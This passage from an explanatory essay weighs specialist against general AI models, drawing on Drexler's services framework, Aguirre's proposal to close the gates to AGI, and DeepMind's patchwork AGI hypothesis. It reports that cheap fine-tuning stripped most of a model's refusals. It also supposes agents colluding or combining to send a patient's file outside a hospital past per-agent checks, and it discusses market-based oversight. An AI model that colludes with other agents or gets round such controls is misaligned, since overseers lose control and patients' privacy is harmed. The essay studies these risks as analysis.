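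Using an American base model would remove most of the objection but sacrifice some quality. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. The chairmen recommend an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery values the report mainly for explaining the risk of America's failure to compete in cheap open models. The objection is to where specialists now get their base models, so an American alternative would not weaken Nadella's argument. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor add that, after June, American models carry political risk too.

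### The employees who supply the judgement

Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor also ask whether employees will want to help train a model on expertise that took them decades to acquire. Workers may suspect their employer will extract what they know and then do without them. Nadella believes human skill will only become more valuable as a firm's own AI improves, because people set the goals and see connections between fields.

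His complaint about the laboratories also applies inside the firm. If a company loses something when a laboratory learns from its corrections, an employee may lose something when the company trains a model on their labels. The company can switch suppliers or negotiate terms, but the employee usually has no claim on the model.

Bridgewater's researchers, writing for Thinking Machines, describe a more reassuring use. They automated document sorting, which investors find trivial, to give them more time for analysis. The published results cover accuracy and cost, not what happened to anyone's job. A task that is trivial for a senior investor may take up much of a junior's day. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor think the outcome depends on trust and bargaining power in each workplace.

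Refusing to help wouldn't necessarily protect anyone. The same column notes that the large laboratories hire knowledge workers to add specialised expertise to their general models. An employee's skill can therefore end up in a general model through someone else who has it, unless the skill is unique to the firm. The workers with the most unusual knowledge have the most bargaining power, and they also supply the part of a specialist model that a laboratory would find hardest to copy.

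### Drexler's services and Aguirre's tools

The safety case for narrow systems predates current models. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, objects to picturing very capable AI as a single mind with its own goals. He starts instead from how people produce AI. Researchers build systems that perform tasks, which he calls services. Research and development is itself a set of tasks, so AI can automate more and more of it, and the improved tools then speed up further research.

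The end point is "comprehensive AI services", a collection that can do any task because it can develop new services as people need them. In the slides for a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler writes that "Automated service development is general intelligence". He allows that AI will become general, but argues that the general ability can belong to the whole system of research and production, without any single agent that has it and pursues its own goals.

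A single specialist service would have no ambitions beyond its task. Scott Alexander's *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence* describes a hypothetical superhuman Google Translate that easily handles hundreds of languages and complicated puns, but has no wish to take over the world or even to become better at translating.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre wants governments to make sure that AI develops in something like this way. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls for society to "close the gates" to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. He defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and considers the common phrase "human-level AI" too vague. Stockfish is skilled at chess but has no generality, so it falls well outside the definition. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre proposes building many other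 forms of AI that remain human tools.

Drexler called his model "mostly descriptive", meaning that he was largely forecasting where AI development would lead. Aguirre, writing six years later, thinks the largest companies are heading for AGI and that people would have to choose to stop them. Both arguments require narrow systems to be good enough to replace a general agent, and safer than one. Whether they are safer depends on whether a specialist really lacks general abilities and whether a collection of specialists avoids the dangers of a general agent.

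### Whether narrow tools are good enough

AlphaFold and GraphCast are the best evidence that narrow tools can bring large benefits. Both depended on precisely stated problems with measured answers, which much office work lacks.

Specialists have had mixed results in direct comparisons with general models. Seto and colleagues trained sixteen specialists that performed about as well as a larger general model, which suggests that a collection of specialists needn't be worse. But each specialist started as a copy of a general model, so the result doesn't help someone who wants to avoid general models altogether.

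None of these comparisons measures how much of a year's varied work one person gets done with narrow tools and another gets done with a general agent for the same money. "Most of the benefit" is therefore still a guess. A general agent has the advantage on work that crosses fields, like the hospital consent form, because a person using narrow tools has to combine the results. Keeping a person involved is much of what Aguirre wants, so he would accept some loss of convenience.

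This loss matters because if general agents do the work better or more cheaply, a company that limits itself to narrow tools will lose customers to one that doesn't. Drexler's forecast depended on services being at least as attractive to build as general agents. Aguirre's proposal can still work if they are less attractive, but only if governments enforce the limit on every serious competitor.

### What a fine-tuned specialist can still do

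Most of today's specialist language models would not satisfy someone who wants a model with only narrow abilities. Harvey's Tenet, for example, consists of Kimi K3 and a LoRA correction, so anyone who has the weights can recover the general model by removing the correction. Tenet was trained for legal work, but K3's knowledge of chemistry or programming is still in the network.

Heavier training does more damage, and the code specialist in the FlexOlmo tests scored barely better than guessing on the broad academic test. But a low score doesn't prove that the ability is gone for good, since more training might bring some of it back. The House report contains a related warning about open weights. Bot Mutiny describes an estimate that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. The estimate concerns a model's willingness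 to help rather than its ability, but it shows how cheaply an owner can undo a restriction that the developer added in training.

A small model trained from scratch on one field, such as Mini-Enedina, has much less to recover. This kind of specialist best fits Aguirre's proposal, but it is also the hardest to extend to law or medicine, because larger specialists did badly without general training first.

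A developer can still limit what a specialist does. If the harness around Bridgewater's model accepts only a label, such as "relevant" or "not relevant", and gives the model no tools, the model can't send a message or move money, whatever abilities remain in its parameters. In Aguirre's terms, this reduces the model's autonomy but not its generality. The same harness would restrict a general model just as tightly, so the safety gain comes from the harness. Specialisation helps indirectly, because a firm that wants one job done has less reason to give the model broad permissions.

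### General ability from many agents

Specialists that each stay within their field might still have broader abilities as a group. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues propose the "patchwork AGI hypothesis", which is that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. In their example, one agent searches for market news and company filings, another extracts revenue and income from the filings, a third analyses trends by running code, and an orchestrator combines the results into a financial report.

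Tomašev and colleagues expect cost to push firms toward networks of specialist agents. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so firms will buy cheaper specialists and then need software that finds the right one and passes work along. Common standards for connecting agents make this easier. Improving that software could also suddenly make the whole network more capable, even if the agents stayed the same. Relying on specialists, which was supposed to keep AI narrow, could therefore help produce general ability, and the people who built each part might not notice. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member can solve alone.

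There is little direct evidence on the hypothesis, which concerns future networks. Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents beat a single agent on financial analysis, the task closest to the DeepMind example, and OpenAI's 10,000 agents solved a famous problem. But the agents in both cases used general models. An experiment to test the hypothesis would need agents that each fail outside their own field, and a wide range of tasks that require several fields.

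The hypothesis is compatible with Drexler's argument, because he already expected general ability to come from a collection of services. Tomašev and colleagues cite him as a precursor. It is harder to reconcile with Aguirre's definition of AGI, which identifies three properties of a system. A regulator who checks each agent separately might find that none has all three, even though the network as a whole does.

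Testing agents separately can miss dangers that arise when they work together. Suppose a hospital has one agent that can read patients' records but can't send anything outside, and another that can send email but can't read the records. Each passes a privacy test, but if they can exchange messages, they can send a patient's file outside the hospital. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) identifies the same gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

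Tomašev and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a system of many agents may be easier to govern than one general agent, because overseers can regulate messages and transactions more easily than an opaque process inside a neural network. They propose markets in which each agent has an identity tied to a legal owner, tamper-proof logs record its actions, and automatic circuit breakers halt trading when activity looks abnormal. Barriers between groups of agents would force a request like the one in the hospital through a monitored gateway.

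Relying on teams of specialist agents may not spread control or reduce risk. Agents could collude, and pricing programs have learned to keep prices high without communicating. Safety checks cost money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers pay more for agents with a safety certificate. People may be unable to review decisions as fast as agents make them, or in such numbers. And when harm passes through many agents, there is no obvious person to hold responsible.

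The design also assumes that agents work where an overseer can see them. A firm that follows the ownership argument and runs a downloaded specialist on its own machines can keep it out of any such market. Governments could require an agent to be registered before it deals with banks or other firms, but that would not cover its work within the company. Tomašev and colleagues recommend testing market designs with prototypes, starting with narrow uses that people can control.
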